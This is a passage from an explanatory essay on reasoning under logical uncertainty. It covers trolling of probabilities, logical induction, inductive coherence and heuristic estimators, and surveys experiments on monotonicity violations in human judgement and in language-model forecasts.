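Readers of the post questioned whether a reasonable function has to handle every infinite set of assumptions, including sets that no program could list. The complaint seems fair, because nobody will ever see infinitely many such conditionals. Someone who has seen twenty has lowered the probability of A from even odds to about one in a million, which may be absurd but isn't certainty. Garrabrant left open whether the theorem needs the third condition. A reader derived that condition from the first two, but Garrabrant replied that the derivation works only for finite sets, and his proof uses the condition for an infinite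 one.

### A reasoner that no troll can lead

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's method for conditioning on proofs without being trollable. The method starts with a fixed distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability. The reasoner imagines that nature draws sentences from μ one at a time and announces each as true, skipping any that would contradict earlier announcements by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The probability of a sentence A is the chance that A is ever announced.

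When someone proves a theorem, the reasoner conditions on its being the next sentence announced, not just on its being true. This limits how far the troll can move the probability of A. As long as A doesn't contradict earlier announcements, it has at least a μ(A) chance of being announced next, however many conditionals A → T the troll has shown. So while A is unsettled, its probability can't fall below μ(A). "Not A" could also come next, so the probability of A can't rise above 1 − μ(not A).

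The probabilities also converge, whatever the order of the proofs. Roughly, this is because for any sentence A, some finite set of sentences is so large that nature will almost certainly announce A or "not A" before any undecided sentence outside it. The set has finitely many truth assignments, so after some point no announcement rules out any more of them, and later theorems hardly change the probability of A. The limit depends only on which sentences nature eventually announces. If these include every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limit is fully coherent.

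The guarantee is weak for all but a few sentences. The probabilities in μ add up to at most 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a μ above 0.01. For every other sentence, the bounds allow swings from 0.01 to nearly 1. A reader commenting on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn version of the argument, made this objection and added that choosing a few sentences to protect seems unnatural when infinitely many others are essentially the same. The lower bound also limits justified revisions. A hundred surprising consequences might be an excellent reason to doubt a conjecture A, but they can't push its probability below μ(A).

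The reasoner also never learns that someone is choosing the proofs. Even after a thousand announcements that all count against A, it expects the next one to be an ordinary draw from μ. Demski gave up some realism here to get convergence, and he still considered logical induction, which is untrollable but not exactly Bayesian, the better method overall.

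## What can be asked of a reasoner who has not found every implication

In 1972 a computer scientist could reasonably have been 90% sure that P ≠ NP and only 50% sure that NP-intermediate problems exist. Three years later Ladner published a proof that the first statement implies the second. Her probabilities had therefore violated monotonicity all along. She was giving at least 40% probability to P ≠ NP being true without any NP-intermediate problems existing, which the theorem rules out.

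She couldn't have seen this without the theorem, and whether she did anything wrong depends on how much logic we can expect a reasoner to know.

### Full coherence as an ideal

On the orthodox view, her probabilities were faulty, and the scoring argument for coherence supports this. Suppose she had given both statements 0.7. If P ≠ NP, both statements are true, and her Brier penalty would have been 0.18 instead of 0.26. If P = NP, both are false, and the penalty would have been 0.98 instead of 1.06. Either way, her penalty would have been 0.08 lower, whether or not anyone knew the theorem.

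But she needed the theorem to find this improvement. People who seem to be reasoning well also fail the same standard. Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, complained in 1967 that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He wanted a theory that took such costs into account.

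A reasoner can be fully coherent by luck. Suppose someone is certain, for no reason, that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is a 9, and it is. This person's opinions about the digit are perfectly coherent, but it would be incoherent to give each possible digit a probability of one tenth. Garrabrant and colleagues say they would be suspicious of the lucky person's reasoning methods.

In *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?*, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane (2012) keep the usual standard of coherence and treat uncertainty about mathematics as a departure from it whose degree can be measured. This seems right as far as it goes, since a standard can be useful even if nobody meets it, and an incoherent person can still try to become less incoherent. But the computer scientist of 1972 could not measure her own incoherence, because doing so also requires knowing the theorem.

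### Counting only what the reasoner knows

In 1950, I. J. Good proposed a weaker standard of coherence for limited reasoners. He later called probabilities *dynamic* if they can change through thinking alone. A chess player's estimate of her chance of winning may fall as she works through the variations, even though the pieces haven't moved. On this view, she can be reasonable both before and after, as long as her probabilities fit the analysis she has done so far.

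Ian Hacking made a related proposal in 1967. A person can know A and know A → B without knowing B, because she may not have made the inference yet. Hacking therefore replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. The computer scientist in 1972 couldn't rule out "P ≠ NP, but there are no NP-intermediate problems", so it counts as possible for her.

The scoring argument then no longer counts against her. If that combination were true, her 0.9 and 0.5 would receive a penalty of 0.26, while the supposedly better 0.7 and 0.7 would receive 0.58. No other pair of numbers beats hers in every case she considers possible. Once she reads Ladner's proof, she can rule out that combination and has to change at least one of her numbers.

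In *Logical Ignorance and Logical Learning*, Richard Pettigrew (2021) builds a version of Bayesianism on Hacking's idea. It has rules for a logically ignorant person's probabilities at one time, rules for updating on a newly learned logical fact, and an account of when logical ignorance is irrational. He keeps the orthodox requirement of logical omniscience only for ideal agents with unlimited computing power and memory.

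Another approach limits the sentences instead of the knowledge. In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), Haim Gaifman requires coherence only within a restricted set of sentences and considers only deductions that stay within that set. The reasoner's probabilities do not have to reflect a proof that uses sentences outside the set. Ladner's proof, for example, depends on facts about an artificial problem that nobody would have put on a list of open questions in 1972.

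This fits how people work, since nobody considers every sentence of arithmetic at once. But what can be asked of the reasoner now depends on which sentences are in the set. With a tiny set, almost nothing is required. As the set grows to include the steps of more proofs, the requirements approach omniscience. Adding a sentence can also make the probabilities already assigned to two others unacceptable, if it supplies the missing step between those two sentences.

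### A rule that allows anything until the proof

Applying the rules only to known implications has the advantage of being feasible, but it is very permissive. It would have allowed the computer scientist to assign a probability of 99% to P ≠ NP and 1% to the existence of NP-intermediate problems until Ladner's paper appeared.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that initially gives every sentence probability 0, searches through all possible proofs, and changes a sentence's probability to 1 when it finds a proof of that sentence. In the limit, it gives probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every other sentence. But its probabilities are useless to anyone who needs to judge how likely a sentence is before the reasoner finds a proof.

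Good judges can form reasonable beliefs about statements they haven't proved. Garrabrant and colleagues use Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy as an analogy. Ramanujan was famous for stating remarkable formulas without rigorous proofs, and Hardy tried to verify them. After Hardy has verified enough of Ramanujan's claims, he begins to trust the later ones, even if their proofs would be far too long for him to find. It would be odd to say that Hardy may believe whatever he likes about the next formula because he hasn't proved it.

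People anticipate implications in the same way, and the earlier bound for uncertain implications already lets these expectations partly constrain their probabilities. If the computer scientist had been 80% sure that someone could derive the existence of NP-intermediate problems from P ≠ NP, her probability for P ≠ NP could have been at most 0.2 higher than her probability for the other statement. Since she gave P ≠ NP a probability of 0.9, she would have had to give the existence of NP-intermediate problems at least 0.7.

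But the bound doesn't determine how strongly she should suspect an implication. Someone who gives probability 0 to every unproved implication, even those that experts confidently expect, satisfies it. A better standard would require the reasoner to learn from experience, as Hardy did. A single pair of conjectures doesn't provide that experience, so the standard has to cover many pairs.

### Inductive coherence

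Suppose program F computes digits of pi from a proved formula, and program G computes them from a formula that somebody found by numerical experiment but nobody can prove. Let Aₙ be the statement "digit number 10ⁿ from F is odd" and Bₙ the statement "digit number 10ⁿ from G is odd". If the unproved formula is correct, Aₙ and Bₙ are equivalent for every n, and running both programs proves each equivalence. The pair for n = 12 takes only a moment to write down, but proving its equivalence by computation might take a trillion steps or more.

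A sensible person who has seen the programs agree on the first few pairs will expect them to agree on the twelfth. She may have no idea whether the digit is odd, but she will give the two statements about the same probability.

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, turn this expectation into a requirement. They consider a program that produces probabilities in stages, with more computation at each stage. A sequence of statements is *quickly computable* if some program lists the statements in order and reaches the nth one in a time polynomial in n. The statements have to be easy to write down, but they may be very hard to prove. Inductive coherence then consists of three conditions:

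- The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
- If each statement in a quickly computable sequence implies the next, the probability of the nth statement at stage n converges.
- If three quickly computable sequences are such that, for every n, one can prove that exactly one of the three nth statements is true, then the probabilities of those statements at stage n tend to a total of 1.

The condition about chains is weaker than monotonicity. A reasoner who knew every implication in the chain could never give a later statement a lower probability than an earlier one. Since no probability exceeds 1, the probabilities would have to converge.

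Garrabrant and colleagues rely mainly on the condition about triples to prove that if Aₙ and Bₙ are quickly computable and provably equivalent for every n, the difference between their probabilities at stage n tends to 0. This holds even if the shortest proofs of equivalence grow faster than exponentially.

The proof is short. Exactly one of Aₙ, "not Aₙ" and a contradiction is true, so the sum of their probabilities tends to 1. The same holds for Bₙ, "not Aₙ" and a contradiction, because Bₙ is equivalent to Aₙ. Subtracting one sum from the other leaves P(Aₙ) − P(Bₙ), which must tend to 0.

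A similar argument covers implications in one direction. If Aₙ implies Bₙ, then exactly one of Aₙ, "Bₙ and not Aₙ", and "not Bₙ" is true. The sum of their probabilities tends to 1, as does P(Bₙ) + P(not Bₙ), so the difference between P(Bₙ) and P(Aₙ) + P(Bₙ and not Aₙ) tends to 0. Since P(Bₙ and not Aₙ) can't be negative, any amount by which P(Aₙ) exceeds P(Bₙ) also tends to 0. The earlier derivation of monotonicity follows the same steps with exact equalities.

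Garrabrant and colleagues give a program that meets these conditions, even though it has to respect equivalences long before it can prove them. It draws other programs at random, with shorter ones more likely, and treats the output of each as a list of claims. It goes through the lists in order and accepts each claim unless it can find a contradiction with the axioms and the claims it has already accepted. The probability of a statement is the chance that it ends up among the accepted claims.

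A program that prints "A₁ is equivalent to B₁", "A₂ is equivalent to B₂" and so on can be short, so at late stages the method almost certainly draws it. The sentences it prints are all theorems, so any list that contradicts them also contradicts the axioms, and the search eventually finds the contradiction. From then on the method accepts the whole pattern, including pairs whose proofs it is far from finding. It will also accept a false pattern until it finds the contradiction, which is why the conditions are only about the limit.

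This method can't be run in practice beyond the first few stages. At stage 5 it already uses 32 random strings of 32 bits each, which gives 2¹⁰²⁴ possible draws, a number with 309 digits. The method has to compute the exact share of those draws that lead it to accept the statement.

Inductive coherence requires Aₙ and Bₙ to have similar probabilities, but it doesn't require those probabilities to be near one half. Garrabrant and colleagues say they have no reason to expect an inductively coherent method to give 10% to the claim that a remote digit of pi is a 7. An inductively coherent reasoner could therefore be badly wrong about how often such claims are true.

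### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant, Nate Soares and three other researchers repaired this omission later in 2016 with *Logical induction*, which replaces the list of conditions with one requirement about betting. The usual Dutch book argument assumes a bookmaker who may know any logical fact. Logical induction considers only bookmakers whose strategies a reasonably fast program can carry out, and it requires only that none of them win without limit.

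The set-up has three parts. The *deductive process* is a slowly growing list of theorems. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The *market* represents the reasoner, who posts prices for sentences each day and must buy and sell at those prices. A *trader* is a strategy that decides each day which shares to buy and sell, given the history of prices. Its computing time on day n must be polynomial in n.

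A trader's cash and shares have a total value in each truth assignment that the theorems listed so far don't exclude. The trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit over time. A market that no such trader can exploit is a *logical inductor*. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce one for any deductive process.

In the example of the two pi programs, if a share in A₁₂ costs 50 cents on day 12 and a share in B₁₂ costs 35 cents, a trader that bets that F and G always agree sells the first share and buys the second.

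| A₁₂ | B₁₂ | Cash from the two trades | Result on the two shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | +0.15 | 0 | +0.15 |
| false | false | +0.15 | 0 | +0.15 |
| true | false | +0.15 | −1.00 | −0.85 |
| false | true | +0.15 | +1.00 | +1.15 |

Until the deductive process establishes that the statements are equivalent, A₁₂ might be true and B₁₂ false, which would leave the trader 85 cents in debt. Once it does, the trader is 15 cents ahead in every remaining case. The trader then looks for another pair with a gap of at least 15 cents and repeats the trade. Because it makes only one trade at a time, it never owes more than 85 cents, and if such gaps keep appearing forever, its profit has no limit. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so from some day on, the gap in the nth pair on day n must stay below 15 cents. The same argument works for 1 cent or any smaller amount,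 so the gap tends to 0.

If Aₙ implies Bₙ but not the other way round, the trader makes the same trade whenever Aₙ costs more than Bₙ. The trader would lose only if Aₙ were true and Bₙ false, and the proof of the implication rules that out.

A trader can exploit mispriced shares even if the shares never pay out. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, neither of two statements can be proved, but their disjunction, "one or the other is true", can. A trader buys ten shares in one statement at 20 cents each and ten in the other at 30 cents each. Once the deductive process lists the disjunction, these holdings, which cost $5, are worth at least $10 in every remaining case. Market prices therefore have to reflect logical relations even between statements that the axioms leave open.

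Three theorems about logical inductors bear directly on implication and equivalence:

- The price of each sentence converges. If it kept swinging between, say, 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- The limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution. If A implies B, the limiting probability of A is at most that of B, and equivalent sentences have the same limiting probability.
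- If a polynomial-time program can list a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this *provability induction*.

Provability induction applies to the sentences "Aₙ is true exactly when Bₙ is", since a program can list these quickly and each is provable. A logical inductor therefore comes to give these equivalences high probability, as well as giving similar probabilities to Aₙ and Bₙ. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate provability induction with a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. For each input n, running the program still proves that its output is 0, 1 or 2. For large enough n, a logical inductor gives the nth of these claims a high probability by day n, however long the run takes.

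Unlike inductive coherence, logical induction also constrains how high the prices are. If no method with similar computing time can find a pattern in the digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If the digits in the pairs above are just as hard to predict, both prices approach 50 cents.

### How such prices can exist

Garrabrant and colleagues also require the number of shares a trader buys to vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale. This restriction makes it possible for the market to withstand every efficient trader, even though the traders see the prices before they trade.

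The need for traders to adjust their trades smoothly as prices change is clearest with a sentence that refers to its own price: "This sentence is true exactly when it costs less than 50 cents." Traders should buy it below 50 cents, when it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, when it is false. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave the market without any stable price. If the trader's purchases instead shrink smoothly to zero and then turn into sales, there is a price at which it makes no trade.

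For any one trader, then, there are prices at which it makes no trades. The construction combines the traders into a single "supertrader", which includes more of them each day. The construction then sets prices that the supertrader can't exploit, so none of the individual traders can make unlimited profits.

### What "in a timely manner" means

Garrabrant and colleagues say that a logical inductor learns patterns "in a timely manner", meaning early compared with the deductive process. In the pi example, the market eventually handles pair number n well by day n, while the proof for that pair may not appear until around day 10ⁿ. A "day" is a step of the algorithm, and the computation for one day can take far longer than 24 hours. *Inductive Coherence*, also by Garrabrant and colleagues, makes the corresponding point about its own method. Its guarantee is stated in terms of the number of stages,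 and the running time of a single stage may be exponential or worse.

What a logical inductor guarantees for an implication depends on which pair and which day one asks about.

| Case | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| One fixed pair, as time goes on | In the limit, A is at most as probable as B |
| Pair n on day n, for a sequence that a fast program can list | Any excess of Aₙ over Bₙ tends to 0 |
| One given pair on one given day | None |

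There is no guarantee for any single day, because a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on finitely many days, as Garrabrant and colleagues prove in an appendix. If dice rolls set all its prices for the first billion days, the market would still satisfy the criterion, because traders would have only a limited time to profit from the random prices.

Even a proof of A → B is not guaranteed to change a logical inductor's probabilities by any particular date. If the inductor still gives A a higher probability than B after the proof, traders can profit every day until the probabilities change. They must therefore change eventually, but that could take a thousand days or a billion. In this respect logical induction requires less than the simple rule about known implications, under which a person has to adjust her probabilities as soon as she accepts the proof.

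The computer scientist of 1972 also gets little help. Her two conjectures don't naturally belong to a long sequence of similar pairs. Repeating the same pair forever makes a sequence, but yields only a guarantee about the limit. Her pair could also be inserted into a sequence of other equivalent pairs, but the theorem allows finitely many exceptions, and hers might be one.

There is no usable rate of convergence either. The trader in the pi example shows how slow the argument can be. If the proof for pair n arrives on day 10ⁿ, a trader that trades on day 12 waits until day one trillion to collect its first 15 cents. If it then finds another gap and trades again, it waits until a day whose number has a trillion and one digits. It needs seven successful trades to earn a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose such traders to make the proofs easy and that a cleverer one would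 profit sooner. But they describe their convergence bounds as poor and call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm also has no way to decide which questions are worth thinking about.

The theorems don't supply probabilities to use, and they can't be used to certify the probabilities anyone already has. They do show that we can ask a reasoner to do more than respect known implications without asking it to be omniscient. A reasoner that has seen a thousand equivalences of the same easily described kind, and still gives the two statements in each new pair probabilities that differ by 0.15, is missing a pattern that a fast program could find. That seems the right criticism of it, and neither full coherence nor the rule about known implications captures it.

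### Demands that no program can meet together

Goldbach's conjecture implies each of its instances. If all the instances are true and a reasoner keeps verifying them forever, one might want the reasoner's probability for the conjecture to approach 1. Gaifman proposed a condition of this kind in 1964.

Logical inductors can become certain of every instance of a general claim without approaching certainty about the claim. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor's limiting probability for a sentence is below 1 if the axioms don't prove the sentence and above 0 if they don't refute it. So if Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable, a logical inductor will become certain that each even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but its probability for the conjecture will converge to a value below 1.

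This problem extends beyond one algorithm. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no program can even approximate beliefs that satisfy Gaifman's condition, are coherent in a weak sense, and avoid extreme probabilities for statements that the axioms leave open. A computable method must therefore drop one of these conditions. Gaifman's seems the easiest to drop, since checking infinitely many instances is no more realistic than being logically omniscient.

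### Different probabilities for equivalent statements

Huang (2019), in *On Learning to Prove*, deliberately drops the rule that equivalent statements have equal probabilities. He wants a theorem prover that uses probabilities to guide its search for proofs. Requiring it to give all equivalent statements equal probabilities from the start would be circular, because finding the equivalences already takes a prover.

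Huang starts from a construction by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who fixed a vocabulary and a limit on how deeply phrases such as "for every" and "there is" may be nested. Hintikka showed how to write a finite list of mutually exclusive descriptions that cover every way the world could be, as far as sentences within that limit can describe it. Each sentence within the limit is equivalent to the claim that one of certain descriptions on the list is true. Huang gives the descriptions weights that add up to 1, and the probability of a sentence is the total weight of its descriptions. Raising the limit splits each description into more detailed ones, which share its weight.

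Some of the descriptions are contradictory, and no program can identify them all. A reasoner therefore gives weight to some contradictory descriptions, which can make it violate monotonicity. Suppose four descriptions have weights 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. Sentence A covers the ones with 0.3 and 0.2, and sentence B covers those with 0.3 and 0.1, so A has probability 0.5 and B has 0.4. If the description with weight 0.2 is contradictory, A implies B, and the reasoner has violated monotonicity without knowing it. Whenever A implies B, A's probability can exceed B's by at most the weight of the undetected contradictory descriptions that A covers and B doesn't.

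A deeper analysis eventually exposes each contradiction. Huang's method then removes the contradictory description and redistributes its weight among the nearest remaining descriptions in the tree, in proportion to their own weights. In the example, all four descriptions are equally close in the tree, so the method divides the remaining weights by 0.8. A falls to 0.375 and B rises to 0.5, which puts them in the right order. If the reasoner starts with some weight on every description that isn't visibly contradictory, its beliefs converge to those of a logically omniscient agent, though no program can compute how deep the analysis must go to expose a given contradiction.

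In the meantime, the probabilities of a statement and its negation still add up to 1, a conjunction is never more probable than either part, and a disjunction is never less probable than either part. But nothing makes the reasoner suspect an equivalence before the analysis reaches it, however many similar ones the reasoner has seen. In this respect, Huang's method is closer to Hacking's than to logical induction.

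It is also impractical. Huang counts 2⁵¹² possible descriptions for a single relation and two individuals, and the number grows faster than exponentially with the depth of nesting. He asks readers to treat the work as a thought experiment. He also suggests shortening the list by treating some combinations of properties as indistinguishable, though this would miss some proofs.

### Standards other than coherence

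In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel start from accuracy. They compare programs by their average squared error on questions drawn from a chosen probability distribution. They call a program an *optimal* estimator if no polynomial-time program has noticeably lower error as the questions get larger.

Something like monotonicity then follows for questions that come in pairs. Suppose the distribution produces pairs in which A implies B, and an estimator often gives A a higher probability than B. Another program can run the same estimator and replace the two probabilities with their average whenever they are out of order. If they were 0.2 apart, this lowers the total penalty by at least 0.02. The new program is nearly as fast and more accurate, so the original wasn't optimal. An optimal estimator may still violate monotonicity, but the average squared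 size of the violations has to become negligible.

This requires neither omniscience nor a proof of each implication, because the rival gains whenever the implications are true. But everything depends on the choice of distribution. A famous conjecture doesn't come from any agreed distribution, so optimality doesn't constrain the probability of that conjecture by itself.

In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set a standard that depends on which arguments the reasoner has been given. They imagine a *heuristic estimator*, an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it and returns a best guess. When no argument connects two quantities, the estimator treats them as independent. A later argument can overturn that assumption, and the estimate may then move in either direction.

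Twin primes are an example. A number N near 10¹⁰⁰ has about a 1 in 230 chance of being prime, and so does N + 2. Treating these as independent gives a chance of about 1 in 52,900 that both are prime. But if N is odd, so is N + 2, which doubles the estimate to 1 in 26,450. Divisibility by 3 then lowers it by a quarter, to about 1 in 35,300, because the chance that 3 divides neither number is 1/3, while independence would give 4/9. None of these steps is a proof, but each estimate was reasonable given the arguments available at the time.

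For two conjectures with no known connection, the presumption of independence gives "A and not B" the probability P(A) × (1 − P(B)). A proof that A implies B reduces this to 0. The reasoner is not at fault for using the earlier value before she has the proof, but she would be if she ignored the proof afterwards. This is close to the rule about known implications, but improves on it, because the probabilities before the proof are no longer arbitrary. They have to follow from independence and whatever weaker arguments the reasoner has.

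It remains hard to say what makes such an estimator good. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If the arguments it already has show that its estimates for some kind of conjecture tend to be too high, it should lower them now instead of waiting for the proofs. The paper explores several ways to make this precise, but finds obstacles to building an estimator that is accurate on average for two estimation problems. The general algorithm is still hypothetical.

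## Testing whether people and language models respect the constraints

Nobody can yet score the computer scientist of 1972 for accuracy, because P ≠ NP is still open. But anyone who knows Ladner's theorem can compare her two probabilities and see that they don't fit together. The same comparison works for any assessor, whether a person or a program:

1. Choose pairs of statements in which A implies B, and pairs in which A and B are equivalent.
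2. Ask for the two probabilities separately, so that the assessor can't fit one answer to the other.
3. Record how often P(A) exceeds P(B), or how often the equivalent statements get different probabilities, and by how much.
4. Repeat the questions to see how much the answers vary.
5. Afterwards, ask whether A implies B. An assessor who doesn't know this hasn't broken the rule about known implications.

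Most experiments don't need the last step because they use obvious implications. For example, a film with a review score of at least 95% also has a score of at least 90%.

### Scatter and stable violations

Suppose an assessor's settled opinions are 0.50 for A and 0.52 for B, which is the right order, but each answer varies around these values with a standard deviation of 0.05. A single pair of answers comes out in the wrong order about 39% of the time. If the assessor answers each question 25 times and we compare the averages, the error rate falls to about 8%. If the settled opinions were instead 0.54 for A and 0.52 for B, which is the wrong order, more repetitions would make the violation clearer.

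Random error in the answers affects equivalences more than implications. Two separate answers are rarely exactly equal, so a noisy assessor slightly violates almost every equivalence. If A implies B and B is much more probable than A, noisy answers can still satisfy the constraint.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, sent every question twice to Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, to measure how much its answers varied between identical requests. The probabilities of "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 1. Jev's probabilities missed this total by 0.064 on average, while the variation between identical requests could account for a miss of only about 0.013.

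Identical requests don't reveal sensitivity to wording. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, therefore asked some questions in three wordings. He gave seven language models short sets of records, such as the track records of news sources, and tested whether their answers satisfied

P(X) = P(Z) × P(X given Z) + P(not Z) × P(X given not Z),

where Z is something the model has to infer, such as whether a source is careful. If Z implies X, this is the equation that made monotonicity automatic in a Bayesian network. Potash measured the gap between the two sides in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near one half.

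Potash estimated the stable part of the gap by squaring the mean gap over the three wordings, subtracting a third of the variance between the gaps, and taking the square root. Gaps of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 have mean 0.2 and variance 0.01, which gives √(0.04 − 0.0033), or about 0.19. Gaps of 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1 average zero, so the estimate is zero. Three answers are too few to judge one question, so he pooled many questions before taking the square root.

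Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26, but the stable part of the gap was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM. Given the sampling error, GLM's stable part could have been zero. (The stable part can exceed the average gap because squaring gives large gaps more weight.) Averaging several answers would therefore remove much of GLM's inconsistency but little of Gemini's.

### The conjunction fallacy

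Psychologists have mostly used conjunctions to test monotonicity in people, since "A and B" obviously implies A. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although the second option implies the first, 85% of the students chose the second.

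Critics replied that the students may have read "bank teller" as a bank teller who isn't a feminist, because it appeared next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". On that reading, neither option implies the other. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the first option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still got the order wrong.

Tversky and Kahneman also ran a version in which each person saw only one of the two options. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high.

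Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig objected that people may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", which needn't obey the laws of probability. Results from questions about counts partly support this objection. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of the 100 men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second. When asked how many of the 100 men fitted each description, only 25% did.

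Asking people to bet avoids the word "probable". In another of their experiments, a die with four green faces and two red ones would be rolled 20 times, and people could win $25 if a sequence of their choice appeared. Two of the options were RGRRR and GRGRRR. GRGRRR contains RGRRR, so it can't appear unless RGRRR does too. Yet about 65% of people bet on the longer sequence, presumably because it looked more typical of a mostly green die. How people read the question may well explain part of the 85% for Linda, but it can't explain why people choose the worse of two bets.

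### Different descriptions of one event

Equivalent descriptions can also get different probabilities. Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. One group gave "natural causes" an average probability of 58%. Others gave averages of 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%.

Experts make the same kind of error. In an earlier study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, car mechanics estimated how likely different causes were when a car wouldn't start. They gave 22% to causes other than the battery, the fuel system and the engine. When the researchers listed some of those other causes separately, the total for causes outside those three systems rose to 44%.

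In 1994 Tversky and Koehler explained these results with *support theory*, in which probabilities attach to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a level of support s, which reflects how much evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

A description that lists an event's parts has at least as much support as one that doesn't. "Heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" can therefore seem more probable than "natural causes", although both describe the same event.

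The formula makes the probabilities of a hypothesis and its complement add up to 1, but the probabilities of three exclusive hypotheses that cover every case can add up to more. Suppose each hypothesis has support 1 when judged separately, but people don't break "not A" down into the other two hypotheses, so it has support 1.6 instead of 2. If the same is true of "not B" and "not C", each hypothesis gets a probability of 1/2.6, or about 38%, and the three add up to about 115%.

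### Incoherent answers from coherent beliefs

A different explanation is that people have coherent beliefs but can only consult them by sampling. In the *Bayesian sampler* of Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater (2020), someone who judges a statement imagines N cases, counts the number S in which it is true, and answers

(S + β) / (N + 2β).

β allows for the small sample and pulls the answer toward one half. If N = 10 and β = 1, a statement with an underlying probability of 0.3 gets an average answer of 4/12, or about 0.33.

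Li and colleagues note that noise-based accounts explain why people satisfy some identities on average and violate others. P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) holds on average because each side has two answers, so the pull toward one half cancels. P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) has two answers on the right but only one on the left, so the pull does not cancel. With N = 10 and β = 1, the right side exceeds the left by 1/12 on average.

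The sampler can also produce a stable conjunction fallacy if people imagine fewer cases for more complicated statements. Suppose someone's underlying probabilities are 0.12 for A and 0.10 for "A and B". If they imagine ten cases for A, their average answer is 2.2/12, or 0.18. If they imagine four for the conjunction, it is 1.4/6, or 0.23. The conjunction gets the higher average answer even though the person believes it is less likely. Repeating the questions therefore shows whether the answers consistently violate monotonicity, but it can't prove that the underlying beliefs are incoherent. This is less of a problem in practice because other people can act only on the answers.

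### Implications in language models

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) introduced the usual design for testing language models in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They took questions about future events from prediction markets and news articles, and used a language model to write a related question for each. Their Consequence check requires P(A) ≤ P(B) when A implies B, and their Paraphrase check requires equal probabilities for equivalent questions. They used another language model call to reject pairs that lacked the intended relation, then had the forecasting model answer each question separately.

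A pair counted as a failure if a trader could guarantee a profit at least as large as from probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for the same event. Near 0 or 1, smaller differences are enough, such as 0.01 and 0.05. OpenAI's o1-mini, a good reasoning model at the time, failed Consequence on 27% of the market questions and 18% of the news questions, and Paraphrase on 56% and 53%. Some of this difference is expected from scatter in the model's answers, because Paraphrase requires equal probabilities, so errors in either direction can violate it.

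Two studies from 2026 tested implications in other kinds of question. Li and colleagues used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies, so "the label is X" implies "the label is not Y". Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, used two-step factual questions, such as where the author of a certain book was born. They assumed that a right answer to the whole question entails a right answer to the second step, so a model should be at least as confident of the second step, given the author, as of the whole question.

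| Study | Model | Source of the probability | Difference that counts | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues | o1-mini | stated by the model | like 0.5 against 0.6 | 27% and 18% |
| Li and colleagues | Jev | the model's direct output | above 0.05 | 8.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | next-word probabilities | above 0.05 | 14.5% |
| Matta and colleagues | Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking | stated by the model | any | 4.9% |
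| Matta and colleagues | Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking | agreement among 16 sampled answers | any | 31.0% |

The last two rows come from the same model. Its stated confidences were nearly all close to 0 or 1, and giving 100% to both A and B satisfies monotonicity trivially. Matta and colleagues therefore regard the 31% as the real rate.

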